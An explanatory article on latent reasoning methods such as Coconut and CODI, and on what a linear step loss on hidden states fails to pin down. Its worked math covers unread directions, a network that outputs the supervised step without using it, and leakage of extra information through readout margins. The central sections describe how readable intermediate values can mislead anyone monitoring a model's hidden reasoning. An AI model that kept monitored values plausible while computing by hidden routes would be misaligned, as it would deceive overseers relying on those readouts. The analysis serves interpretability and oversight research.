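# What linear supervision of hidden states leaves undetermined about a model's computation

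## Latent reasoning and the supervision of hidden states

Latent reasoning is multi-step computation that a language model carries out in its hidden states, the vectors of numbers inside it, instead of in written text. People can't read these vectors directly, so some researchers train models to keep chosen hidden states readable. They pick a solution to each training problem and penalise the model whenever a simple function of a hidden state fails to give the right intermediate result. This makes the intermediate results easy to read off, but it is much less clear that it makes the model use them.

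Suppose a model is asked how many pens there are in three boxes that each hold 4 red pens and 5 blue pens. A trainer may want the model to add first, 4 + 5 = 9 pens per box, and then multiply, 3 × 9 = 27. The *intended steps* are the intermediate results that the trainer wants the model to compute and use. A model that writes out its working prints the 9 before the 27, but a latent reasoner prints only the 27, so anyone looking for the 9 has to examine its hidden states.

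### Hidden states and linear readouts

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each token has a position in the sequence. The model converts each token into a vector of $d$ numbers, called its embedding, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers (probably around 100 in frontier models, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese*). Each layer takes in and outputs one vector per position. The vector at position $t$ after layer $\ell$ is a hidden state, $h_t^{\ell}$. Research on latent reasoning mostly uses small models. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (Cui, Dai and colleagues, 2026) uses two typical ones: GPT-2 ($d = 768$), which OpenAI released in 2019, and a Llama model from Meta ($d = 2{,}048$).

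Positions exchange information through attention. Within a layer, the model compares the vector at one position with the vectors at that position and all earlier ones, and turns the comparisons into weights that add up to 1. It then uses these weights to mix information from those positions, and adds the mixture to the original vector. So a later position can draw directly on any earlier one. For example, the position where the model produces "27" can attend to the "three", the "4" and the "5" in the question, whatever the positions in between contain.

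To predict the next token, the model multiplies the last layer's hidden state $h_t$ by a matrix $W$, called the vocabulary head, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities: $p = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$. The vocabulary head is a *linear readout*, which is a matrix applied to a hidden state to predict a value. Another readout might have one row for each whole number from 0 to 99 and predict the number with the highest score.

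Researchers can fit such a matrix to a trained model, without changing the model's weights, to find out what its hidden states contain. They call a readout used this way a *probe*. They can also train the model and the readout together, so that the model's weights change until the readout succeeds. To do this, they have to choose a layer and a position where each intermediate step should appear. The hidden state there is the *designated state* for that step.

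### Coconut and CODI

A model can do only a fixed amount of step-by-step computation in one pass through its layers. Chain-of-thought reasoning gets around this limit by having the model write down intermediate results, which become input for later passes. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, found that a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of school mathematics problems when it wrote out a solution first, and 5.2% when they trained it to give the answer directly. But every written token requires another pass, and most of the tokens in a chain only make it fluent.

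Coconut, short for "Chain of Continuous Thought", lets a model reason without writing out its intermediate steps. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, and later work such as *Hybrid Reasoning Agents* (2026) uses it as a baseline. Normally, the model computes token probabilities $\mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$ from the last layer's hidden state $h_t$, picks a token, and takes that token's embedding as its next input. In Coconut's latent mode, it takes $h_t$ itself as the next input. Hao and colleagues call each vector fed back this way a continuous thought. After a set number of continuous thoughts, a special marker switches the model back to text, and it writes the answer.

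A model does not learn this from questions and answers alone, so training goes in stages. The model first learns from ordinary written solutions. At stage $k$, the trainers replace the first $k$ written steps with $k \times c$ continuous thoughts, where $c$ is a small number (2 for mathematics). In the pens example, stage one would replace "4+5=9" with two continuous thoughts and leave "3×9=27" in writing. Stage two would replace that line as well.

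The loss covers only the text that remains after the thoughts. During stage one, the loss rewards carrying the 9 forward because the model must still write "3×9". By stage two, the only remaining target is 27, and no part of the loss involves the 9. Hao and colleagues state that their objective pushes a continuous thought to help predict what comes next, rather than to compress the text it replaced.

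*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) does without the stages. It trains one model as both a teacher, which learns to write out the steps and the answer, and a student, which sees only the question and runs through six continuous thoughts before answering. The training loss is a weighted sum of the teacher's errors on its text, the student's errors on the answer, and a distillation term. The distillation term is the average absolute difference between the teacher's and the student's hidden states at every layer, measured at a single token, the colon in "The answer is:". Its gradient passes only through the student's hidden states. The teacher can attend to the written steps when it reaches the colon, so the student has to learn to arrive at a similar state without them.

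When Shen and colleagues removed the distillation term, GPT-2's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 43.7% to 24.5%. They also had to leave the last written step out of the teacher's text, because keeping it lowered accuracy to 31.7%. If the text includes "3×9=27", the teacher can copy the 27, and its hidden state at the colon holds little worth imitating.

CODI never assigns intermediate results to particular thoughts, but Shen and colleagues could often find them by multiplying the thoughts by the vocabulary embeddings and looking at the five top-scoring tokens. Among problems the model answered correctly, the decoded results matched the reference solution 97.1% of the time for those with one step and 75.0% for those with three.

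### The training objective

Supervision of hidden states goes further and gives particular states a labelled target. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026), in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*, write the objective in its general form:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$$

The *answer loss* $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}}$ is the penalty for a wrong final answer, and the *step loss* $\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$ is the penalty for a wrong readout of an intermediate step. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the second counts against the first. With a linear readout, the step loss is

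$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = \sum_k \mathrm{CE}(W h_k,\, s_k)$$

where $h_k$ is the designated state for step $k$, $s_k$ is the correct value of that step, and CE is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the readout gives to the correct value. If the pens problem has one designated state, for the 9, its step loss is $-\log p(9)$. A readout that gives 9 a probability of one half incurs a loss of about 0.69, and the loss approaches zero as the probability approaches 1.

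The answer loss depends on the probability of 27 and the step loss on the probability of 9. Neither loss measures whether the 27 depends on the 9.

Researchers have used several forms of step loss:

- A small linear head. Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, trained transformers to work out the values of named variables that depend on one another, in arithmetic modulo 23. Their model runs the same block of layers repeatedly. After each run, one shared matrix reads off the value of every variable, and the loss penalises errors on those that the model could have computed by then.
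- The model's own vocabulary head, as in LOTUS, the method of Fan and colleagues. Each latent position must give the corresponding token of the written solution.
- An auxiliary decoder. In SIM-CoT, by Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), a second language model has to write out a step from a single latent state, and the trainers discard it afterwards.
- A target vector. A method called CoLaR, which Cui and colleagues describe, averages the vectors of several consecutive tokens from the written solution and trains a latent state to match the average. CODI's distillation term also matches vectors, but only at the colon.

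The small head and the vocabulary head are linear readouts. An auxiliary decoder can extract information that no single matrix could. A target vector specifies a value for every coordinate of the state, including those a readout would not use.

### Two datasets

GSM8K is a set of 8,500 school math word problems that Cobbe and colleagues commissioned from human writers. Each takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In one problem, John cuts his grass to 2 inches, it grows half an inch a month, he cuts it again when it reaches 4 inches, and each cut costs 100 dollars. Four steps give his yearly cost: 4−2=2, 2/0.5=4, 12/4=3, 100×3=300. Researchers usually train latent reasoning models on an expanded set of about 385,000 problems, made with GPT-4, whose solutions are bare equations like these. This format suits a step loss well because every step ends in a number that can serve as a label.

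ProsQA, a dataset Hao and colleagues built to test planning, poses graph reachability problems in words. Each problem lists facts about invented categories ("Tom is a terpus", "Every terpus is a brimpus", "Every brimpus is a lempus") and then asks whether Tom is a lempus or a scrompus. Each fact is an arrow between two nodes. A path of arrows leads from Tom to one of the two options and none leads to the other, so blind guessing gets half the questions right. On average, a graph has 23 nodes and 36 arrows, and the shortest path to the answer takes 3.8 steps. Problems have an average of 1.6 such shortest paths, so the written solution is often one of several equally short ones.

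The two datasets behave very differently. These are the accuracies that Hao and colleagues obtained with GPT-2, in per cent:

| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Written steps | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Answer only | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 97.0 |
| Coconut without the stages | 14.4 | 76.1 |
| Coconut's stages, with fixed "pause" tokens instead of fed-back states | 24.1 | 96.6 |

Feeding the hidden state back, as Coconut does, raises the GSM8K score by ten points over using a fixed token that carries no information from one step to the next. It adds almost nothing on ProsQA, where nearly all of Coconut's advantage comes from the staged training. A high ProsQA score is therefore weak evidence that a model reasons through its continuous thoughts.

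### Readable steps and used steps

Suppose a trainer has supervised the pens problem successfully, so that the readout gives 9 and the model answers 27. These results don't show that the model added 4 and 5 and then multiplied the sum by 3, for two reasons.

One is that a correct readout of 9 does not show that the model uses 9. The later layers also have access to the designated state, but they need not take the 9, or anything else, from it. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal, Palmeira Ferraz and colleagues (2026) compared CODI with a pause-token model like the one in the last row of the table. Correct intermediate results appeared more often in the pause-token model's hidden states than in CODI's. Yet deleting the latent positions at test time lowered the pause-token model's GSM8K accuracy by only 5 points (from 26.4% to 21.4%), while it lowered CODI's by 16 (from 41.8%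 to 25.6%). The model with the more readable steps therefore seems to have relied on them less. But neither model had a step loss, and deleting positions can hurt a model for reasons unrelated to their contents, so the comparison is not conclusive for supervised states.

The other claim is that a model can solve the task without computing 9, for instance by counting 12 red pens and 15 blue ones. Cui and colleagues found that CODI, on the Llama model, could even solve around 30% of GSM8K with its continuous thoughts switched off. They saw less of this in methods with stronger supervision, so a step loss may well help, but it also makes the problem harder to spot. A model that counts by colour will still have to produce a 9 in the designated state, because the step loss penalises it otherwise, but only the readout will use that 9.

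What linear supervision leaves undetermined matters more as developers look for ways to do more reasoning inside the model. Developers currently read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. In September 2026, *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its Astra model with "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more computation before it writes anything down (Hashim, 2026, *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, which would leave much of its reasoning in text. If more of that reasoning does move into hidden states, supervised readouts are an obvious substitute for the missing text, but they are a good substitute only if they give the values the model uses.

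The same applies to correcting a model. Someone who finds a mistake in a written solution can edit the line and let the model continue from there. Latent reasoning has no such line, as Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*. Overwriting a supervised state could serve the same purpose, but only if the model uses that state to compute its answer. In the pens example, changing the 9 to a 10 should change the answer to 30, but if the model counts by colour, it will still answer 27.

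## What a linear readout loss fixes and what it leaves free

A model that counts the pens by colour can satisfy the step loss because that loss depends on only part of the designated state. The rest of the state can hold anything, including an answer the model reached another way. The size of this unconstrained part depends on the readout, and we can calculate it with a few lines of algebra.

### The gradient of the step loss

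Let the designated state $h$ have $d$ coordinates, and let the readout $W$ have one row $w_c$ for each of $C$ possible values. As before, $p = \mathrm{softmax}(z)$ with scores $z = Wh$, and the step loss is $-\log p_s$ for the correct value $s$. Write $y$ for the vector with a 1 in position $s$ and zeros elsewhere. The derivative of the loss with respect to the scores is $p - y$, and the chain rule carries it back to the hidden state:

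$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = W^{\top}(p - y) = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)\, w_c$$

Murugan (2026), in *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?*, uses the same formula for a vocabulary head.

The entries of $p$ add up to 1, and so do the entries of $y$, so the coefficients $p_c - y_c$ add up to zero. Subtracting the same row from every row therefore leaves the sum unchanged:

$$\nabla_h \mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = \sum_c (p_c - y_c)(w_c - w_1)$$

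The term for $c = 1$ is zero, so the gradient for any input is a combination of the remaining $C - 1$ differences between rows. Their span is the *readout subspace*, the directions of the hidden state that can change the readout's prediction. It has at most $C - 1$ dimensions, and the directions perpendicular to it are the *unread directions*.

A 100-class head on a state with 2,048 coordinates has a readout subspace of at most 99 dimensions, which leaves at least 1,949 dimensions unread. On GPT-2, whose states have 768 coordinates, the same head leaves at least 669 unread. A readout that chooses between two options depends on a single direction.

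Moving a hidden state along an unread direction does not change the step loss, however far it moves. This is stronger than a zero gradient, which only shows that a loss is flat nearby. If $u$ is an unread direction, $w_c \cdot u$ is the same for every $c$. Moving from $h$ to $h + u$ therefore adds the same number to every score, which leaves the softmax probabilities and the loss unchanged. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, call the directions that a whole set of probes misses the "probe-invisible subspace". Adding readouts shrinks this subspace. For example, ten separate 100-class heads on one state could together cover up to 990 dimensions.

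### Regression and whole-vector targets

A readout can also predict the number itself instead of choosing among classes. With a prediction $a \cdot h + b$ and the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}(a \cdot h + b - s)^2$, the gradient with respect to $h$ is $(a \cdot h + b - s)\,a$. This is always a multiple of $a$, so the loss depends on only one direction out of 2,048. Predicting $m$ numbers at once raises this to at most $m$ directions. Regression fixes the state's position along $a$ exactly, whereas cross-entropy is low once the correct value scores well above the others.

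A loss that matches the hidden state $h$ to a target vector $t$, by contrast, depends on every direction of $h$. The gradient of $\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert h - t \rVert^2$ is $h - t$, which can point anywhere. The absolute difference that CODI uses also depends on every direction.

| Step loss on a state with 2,048 coordinates | Directions it depends on | What a low loss fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Regression to one number | 1 | the position along that direction |
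| 100-class head | at most 99 | a clear lead for the correct value |
| Full vocabulary head | up to 2,048 | a clear lead for the correct token |
| Target vector | 2,048 | the whole state, up to the remaining error |

A target vector is only as informative as its source, and it constrains only the state it applies to. CODI's loss matches every coordinate of the hidden state at one position, just before the answer. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained CODI on chains of arithmetic modulo 50, where each new value is the previous one times an input, plus 1. In chains with two such operations, the intermediate value was readable throughout the six continuous thoughts, with an average probability between 0.36 and 0.71. With four or more operations, only the last one or two intermediate values were reliably readable. The loss had left the model free to drop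 most of the steps from the other positions.

### Two states with the same readout

A toy version of the pens question shows what an unread direction can do. Let the designated state have four coordinates, and let the readout choose between 8, 9 and 10 using the first three:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0\\ 0&1&0&0\\ 0&0&1&0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad h_A = (0,5,0,0), \qquad h_B = (0,5,0,27)$$

Both states produce the scores (0, 5, 0), so both give 9 a probability of $e^5/(e^5+2) \approx 0.987$, for a step loss of about 0.013. The gradient is also the same for both, roughly (0.007, −0.013, 0.007, 0), with the last coordinate exactly zero. With three classes and four coordinates, the two unread directions are the fourth coordinate and (1, 1, 1, 0), which raises all three scores equally.

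Suppose the first state comes from a model whose later layers multiply the winning value by 3. The second comes from a model whose earlier layers counted by colour and put the total in the fourth coordinate, which its later layers just copy. Both models answer 27 and have the same step loss and answer loss. They differ only if someone changes the first three coordinates, for instance to (0, 0, 5) so that the readout gives 10, which changes the first model's answer but not the second's.

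### A network that writes the step and never uses it

The toy example generalises to any network that solves the task. With enough spare room, a larger network can have the same answer loss as the original and a step loss as close to zero as desired, while its answers do not depend on the supervised values.

The proof is a construction. Run the solver next to a second network that computes only the step, and give each its own coordinates, attention heads and neurons. At the designated state, the combined vector is

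$$h = (a,\; \kappa\, e_s)$$

where $a$ is the solver's hidden state, $e_s$ is a vector of $C$ coordinates with a 1 in the position of the correct value, and $\kappa$ is a positive number. Let the readout be the identity matrix on the last $C$ coordinates and zero on the rest. The correct value then scores $\kappa$ and every other value scores 0, so the step loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = \log\!\left(1 + (C-1)\,e^{-\kappa}\right)$$

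With 100 classes and $\kappa = 10$, this is about 0.0045, and it keeps falling as $\kappa$ grows.

We now set to zero every weight through which the solver's parts could read the last $C$ coordinates. Layer by layer, the solver then receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs as it did alone, so its answer and the answer loss are unchanged on every question.

A network that does derive its answer from the step, and reaches the same two losses, has the same total loss $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ans}} + \lambda \mathcal{L}_{\text{step}}$ for every value of $\lambda$, so putting more weight on the step loss doesn't separate the two networks.

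The argument needs several assumptions:

1. There is room for both computations. The state needs $C$ coordinates that the solver does not use (or $C-1$, with a more economical code), and the earlier layers need spare neurons and attention heads.
2. The step is computable in time. The text up to the designated position has to determine it, and the layers below the designated state have to be deep enough to work it out.
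3. The readout can use the new coordinates. A head that trains along with the model can do this. A fixed readout might already depend on directions that the solver needs.
4. The solver has its own route to the answer, through the unread directions or through other positions. An architecture that lets only the supervised values through would break the argument.
5. The two sets of coordinates do not affect each other through normalisation, the rescaling that most language models apply to each state before a layer reads it.

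In Coconut, the zero weights must also apply when the state re-enters the first layer.

Enlarging a model can always create the room. Gesmundo and Maile (2023) proved in *Composable Function-preserving Expansions for Transformer Architectures* that one can add neurons, attention heads, hidden coordinates and whole layers to a transformer without changing its output. Their proof sets the weights that write to the new coordinates to zero and lets the weights that read from them be anything. The construction above does the reverse, because the new coordinates have to hold the step.

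Everything above is about which weights exist, and training may or may not find them. The limits below concern how often the exact assumptions hold.

### Readouts as wide as the vocabulary

The dimension count assumes that the readout has fewer classes than the state has coordinates. This assumption fails for the vocabulary head that LOTUS uses for its step loss. GPT-2's head has 50,257 rows for 768 coordinates, so the differences between rows can easily span the whole space and leave no direction completely unread.

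If training specified every token's score, such a head would determine the state completely. Lee and Kondor prove a version of this for two models that give identical scores on all inputs. If both readouts have full rank and the hidden states span the space, exactly one invertible linear map turns one model's states into the other's. If the models also share a readout, their states are identical.

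A step loss only specifies which token should have the highest logit. Suppose the right token's logit exceeds each of the 50,256 others by at least 20. The loss is then at most about 0.0001. The state can move in any direction, and the loss stays below 0.016 as long as none of these margins shrinks by more than 5. The vectors that satisfy a wide readout therefore fill a region with as many dimensions as the state. Movement within this region is limited in every direction, whereas a narrow readout leaves some directions completely unconstrained. The gradient is small inside the region because $p - y$ shrinks towards zero as the right token's probability approaches 1.

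*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) proves that two hidden dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability, to any precision, for a vocabulary of any size. For example, if the tokens' rows in the vocabulary head lie at different points on a circle, a state that points towards one of them gives that token the highest score, and lengthening the state raises its probability. The rows of a head trained on ordinary text are arranged much less conveniently, so this shows only how few dimensions are needed in principle to identify a token.

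Trained heads also have nearly unread directions. A matrix's singular values measure how strongly it responds along different directions. In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found that the 768 singular values of GPT-2's vocabulary head drop sharply to near zero for about the last dozen.

Models use such directions in their computation. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) studied the 5% of directions to which the vocabulary head responds least, 205 in each of two models. They gave the models random sequences of 64 tokens followed by an exact repeat, which a language model normally copies almost perfectly. They then swapped the hidden states' components along these directions between sequences, across four consecutive layers. In Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, copying accuracy fell nearly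 to zero. Swapping components along other directions, chosen to damage ordinary text prediction equally, left copying largely intact.

Kuleshova and colleagues also tested questions that come with a passage containing a false fact. Qwen3-8B normally preferred the passage's answer in 88% of cases. Scrambling the weakly read directions across positions cut this to 22%, while the equally damaging control cut it only to 81%. Accuracy fell by only one or two points on yes/no questions that test remembered facts without a passage. In Llama-3.1-8B, preference for the passage's answer fell less, from 83% to 65%. These results show that later layers can depend heavily on content that a vocabulary readout barely registers. They don't show where a supervised model would keep its answer, because neither model had a step loss.

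### Unread directions still change during training

The step loss does not depend on the unread directions, but they still move when the model trains, for three reasons.

To begin with, training changes weights, not hidden states, and the same weights affect many coordinates. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $h$ with respect to the weights, let $g$ be the gradient derived above, and let $\eta$ be the size of the training step. One step of gradient descent changes the state by about $-\eta J J^{\top} g$. Take a state with one read and one unread coordinate, and suppose

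$$J J^{\top} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = (g_1, 0)$$

The change is then $-\eta\,(2g_1,\, g_1)$. The unread coordinate moves half as far as the read one, as a side effect. This movement doesn't affect the step loss, so the step loss can't correct it.

The answer loss matters more because its gradient reaches the designated state through the later layers and can point in any direction, including those the readout doesn't use. If storing 27 in the fourth coordinate lowers the answer loss, training will move the state that way, and the step loss won't oppose this change. A direction the readout doesn't use may therefore be among the most heavily trained in the state.

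The readout also changes if it trains along with the model. The gradient for row $c$ is $(p_c - y_c)\,h$, which includes the unread part of $h$. In the toy example, the second state's fourth coordinate is 27, so the gradient in that coordinate is −0.36 for the row of 9 and +0.18 for each of the rows of 8 and 10. After a single update, the readout depends on a coordinate that it did not depend on before. If every question involved three boxes, the 27 would determine the 9, and the readout could end up inferring the step from the answer.

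A readout's own updates can matter a lot to training. When the vocabulary is much larger than the hidden state, part of the error in the scores can't reach the hidden state and can only train the head. When Murugan removed that part from the head's updates in a small language model, validation loss rose from 2.26 to 2.89. A narrow head's updates can rotate the unread directions during training, but at least $d - (C - 1)$ directions always remain unread, and the rotation slows as the readout's errors shrink.

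Some training objectives act directly on the unread directions. *A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (2021) treats the last hidden states as free variables and penalises their size as well as the classifier's. Under a penalty $\mu\lVert h \rVert^2$, any unread component increases the penalty without reducing the step loss, so the state that minimises the two together has no unread component. Training can still favour such a component if it lowers the answer loss by more than it adds to the penalty. In practice, as the paper notes, people usually penalise the size of the weights instead, which acts on the unread directions less directly.

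### Normalisation and limited capacity

Many current language models use RMSNorm, which divides every coordinate by the root mean square of all of them and then applies learned scaling factors. Unread directions can therefore affect a readout that comes after the normalisation. With the scaling factors at 1, the first toy state, (0, 5, 0, 0), has a root mean square of 2.5 and becomes (0, 2, 0, 0). The second, (0, 5, 0, 27), has a root mean square of 13.7 and becomes about (0, 0.36, 0, 1.97). The readout still gives 9 the highest score in both cases, but storing the answer makes the step harder to read, raising the step loss from 0.24 to 0.87.

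GPT-2 uses this effect. Stolfo and colleagues found neurons in its last layer that write almost entirely to the directions the vocabulary head barely reads. These neurons make the state longer, so the normalisation shrinks all the scores. This lowers the model's confidence but rarely changes its top prediction. Stolfo and colleagues also found similar neurons in several other models, including the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA 2.

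With normalisation, the existence argument no longer holds exactly. Gesmundo and Maile correct for empty coordinates by rescaling RMSNorm with a constant, and *LEMON* (2023) gives a similar correction. But coordinates that hold a value change the root mean square by an amount that depends on the rest of the state, so a constant cannot correct for them.

The result still holds approximately, because the extra content can be small. If the second toy state stores 0.27 instead of 27, its step loss after normalisation is 0.2402, compared with 0.2395 for the state that stores nothing. A later layer can multiply the stored value by 100 to recover the answer. In the general construction, the step's coordinates can be tiny and the readout's weights correspondingly large, which makes the disturbance to the solver as small as arithmetic precision allows.

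Limited capacity is a more serious obstacle. The intended solution to the pens question takes one addition and one multiplication. Counting by colour takes two multiplications and one addition, and a model that counts this way under a step loss must also compute 4 + 5, for four operations in all. If neurons are scarce, the extra operations may raise the loss elsewhere, which would give the intended solution an advantage. The readout also takes up coordinates. A 100-class code uses about 13% of GPT-2's width, though only about 5% of a state with 2,048 coordinates.

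Depth can favour either solution. If every workable solution passes through the same long chain of intermediate results, a model that keeps a separate copy for the readout has to compute the chain twice, while one that reuses the supervised values computes it once. But if the designated state is near the last layer, few layers remain for turning a 9 into a 27, and computing the 27 in parallel in earlier layers may be easier.

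### Erasing a step from a state

Deleting the readout subspace from a hidden state removes everything the step loss depends on, but not necessarily the step itself. This limits what we can learn about a model by deleting the subspace and checking the answer. In the second toy state, the deletion leaves (5/3, 5/3, 5/3, 27). The readout now gives 8, 9 and 10 equal probability, but the fourth coordinate is still 27, so the model's answer doesn't change. Whenever the number of boxes is fixed, a new readout could use that coordinate to recover the 9.

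Linear concept erasure has the stronger goal of making the step undetectable by any linear readout. *LEACE* (2023), short for "least-squares concept erasure", proves that no linear readout can beat the best constant guess under any convex loss, such as cross-entropy, if and only if the average hidden state is the same for every value of the step. Equal averages are sufficient because replacing each state with its class average never raises a linear readout's expected convex loss. When the averages are equal, this replacement makes the readout's output constant, so the original readout's loss can't be lower than that of the best constant guess.

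An equivalent condition is that no coordinate of the state has any covariance with the label. This leads to a formula for the smallest edit that does the job:

$$r(h) = h - A^{+} P A\,(h - \mathbb{E}[h])$$

The matrix $A$ rescales the states so that they vary equally in all directions, $P$ projects onto the directions in which the rescaled states covary with the labels, and $A^{+}$ undoes the rescaling. The edit removes at most $C - 1$ dimensions, which is also the most that a readout can use. The removed dimensions generally differ from the ones a readout uses, because we compute them from how the states vary with the step and not from the rows of any one readout.

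In an experiment with BERT, an older language model from Google, using *LEACE* to erase a word's part of speech, which had 18 classes, removed 17 dimensions. An earlier method, which repeatedly fits a probe and deletes the directions it uses, had removed 360 dimensions after 20 rounds, and a new probe could still predict part of speech better than the best constant guess.

Information can survive linear erasure in other forms. Suppose a coordinate is 0 for one value of a step, and is −1 or +1 with equal chance for another. Both averages are zero, so no linear readout helps, but the coordinate's absolute value separates the two perfectly. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear score can remain useful for ranking. If the coordinate for the second value is instead +1 three-quarters of the time and −3 otherwise, its average is still zero, but it exceeds the first value's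 0 in 75% of comparisons.

Neural networks can learn to use what erasure leaves behind. *Slowing Learning by Erasing Simple Features* (2025) reports that networks trained on data with the linear information erased consistently ended with a higher loss. Erasing quadratic information as well usually slowed learning further, but in some networks the loss fell sharply after about 16 epochs and ended lower than on the unedited data, apparently because the erasure had added new, more complex clues. A transformer's later layers are also nonlinear, so they could in principle use a step that no linear readout can find.

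Much of the information language models use seems to be linearly available. When *LEACE* erased part of speech at the input to every layer of a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the model's loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. But how easily a probe can read a property from a layer doesn't show how much the model relies on it there. In BERT, erasing part of speech from a single layer had only a mild effect until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11, whereas probes read part of speech best from earlier layers.

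Erasure can also remove more than the supervised value. If every question involves three boxes, both toy models' states depend only on the 9, or whichever number replaces it in another question. Equalising the averages then makes all the states identical, which removes the stored 27 along with the 9. The model that counts by colour therefore fails as badly as the one that multiplies the 9 by 3, even though it never used the supervised value. To distinguish the models, a researcher has to change the 9 in the readout subspace and leave the 27 unchanged.

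## Extra information inside the supervised values

It may be impossible to change the 9 without also changing the 27, because the readout subspace can also encode the 27. The step loss only requires the correct value to score clearly higher than the others, so a model can encode other information in the size of the margin. This is *leakage*, meaning extra information in the supervised values beyond the labelled step.

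### Two states that both read 9

Take the toy readout again, which scores 8, 9 and 10 using the first three coordinates. Suppose every box holds 9 pens, and compare a question about three boxes with one about four. A model that counts by colour could store its total in the score for 9:

$$h_{3} = (0,\,5.27,\,0,\,0), \qquad h_{4} = (0,\,5.36,\,0,\,0)$$

Both states give 9 a probability of about 0.99. A later layer can take the gap between the top score and the others, subtract 5 and multiply by 100, which gives 27 for the first state and 36 for the second. The gap lies entirely in the readout subspace, so removing the directions the readout does not use would not change it.

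The step loss penalizes this slightly, because a larger lead always lowers that loss. But the two states' losses differ by less than 0.001 (0.0102 and 0.0094), and storing the total could lower the answer loss by far more.

The losing scores can hold even more extra information. A 100-class readout has 99 independent differences between scores. For instance, whether 8 or 10 comes second could encode a yes-or-no fact about the question. Even under regression, predicting 9.0027 when the target is 9 adds only about 0.000004 to the loss, and the decimals still contain the 27.

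### Concept bottleneck models

Most of the evidence on leakage comes from concept bottleneck models, which are image classifiers that must predict human-named concepts and then classify from those predictions alone. One dataset in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) has 11,788 photographs of birds from 200 species, with 112 yes-or-no labels for features such as colour and shape. The model's first stage predicts these features from the photograph, and the second predicts the species from the features. Researchers often train both stages jointly, using the same objective as before with a concept loss in place of the step loss.

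The second stage receives only the predicted concept values (some variants add a side channel, which a later section covers), whereas the later layers of a language model can also use directions that the supervision doesn't read. Any other information about the input must therefore reach the second stage through those values. They are usually "soft", meaning that each is a probability such as 0.83, or the score it is computed from, rather than a yes or no.

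### The digit parity experiment

In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) gave a model two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", for the task of telling whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. They removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images, so the correct value of both concepts was always "no". A model that knew only these correct values could only guess, and would be right half the time.

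The first network was trained on the two concepts and then frozen. A second network, trained to predict parity from the first network's two probabilities, was right 69% of the time.

It could do this because the first network's probabilities varied from image to image, even though the right answer was always "no". The probability depends on how far an image is from the boundary between 4s and everything else, so it reflects what the image looks like. Mahinpei and colleagues found that the outputs for "is a 4" and "is a 5" had correlations of −0.72 and −0.67 with the direction along which the images vary most. That direction alone predicts parity correctly 86% of the time.

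The first network finished training before parity was introduced, so leakage can arise without an answer loss. Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, repeated the test with a simpler second stage that looks up the three most similar training examples. It scored 67.3% using the probabilities, and 50.5% when they first converted each probability to a yes or no.

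Joint training adds an incentive to encode extra information in the concept outputs. In another test by Mahinpei and colleagues, the answer was whether at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the concepts covered only the first two. If those two have the same sign, they determine the answer. Otherwise it depends on the third number, and a guess is right half the time, so the true concepts allow 75% accuracy. A jointly trained model with only two concept outputs got over 90%. Each output also partly predicted the sign of the third number, for which the model had no label.

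### Measuring leakage

The mutual information $I(A;B)$ is the amount by which knowing $A$ reduces uncertainty about $B$. It is zero if the two are independent, and one bit if $A$ settles which of two equally likely values $B$ has. Write $c_i$ for the true value of concept $i$, $\hat{c}_i$ for the predicted value and $y$ for the correct answer. There are two kinds of leakage:

- Task leakage, where a predicted concept carries more information about the answer than the true concept does: $I(\hat{c}_i; y) > I(c_i; y)$.
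- Inter-concept leakage, where it carries more information about another concept than the true concept does: $I(\hat{c}_i; c_j) > I(c_i; c_j)$.

Parisini and colleagues turned both into scores between 0 and 1. Their task leakage score for one concept is

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i = \max\!\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

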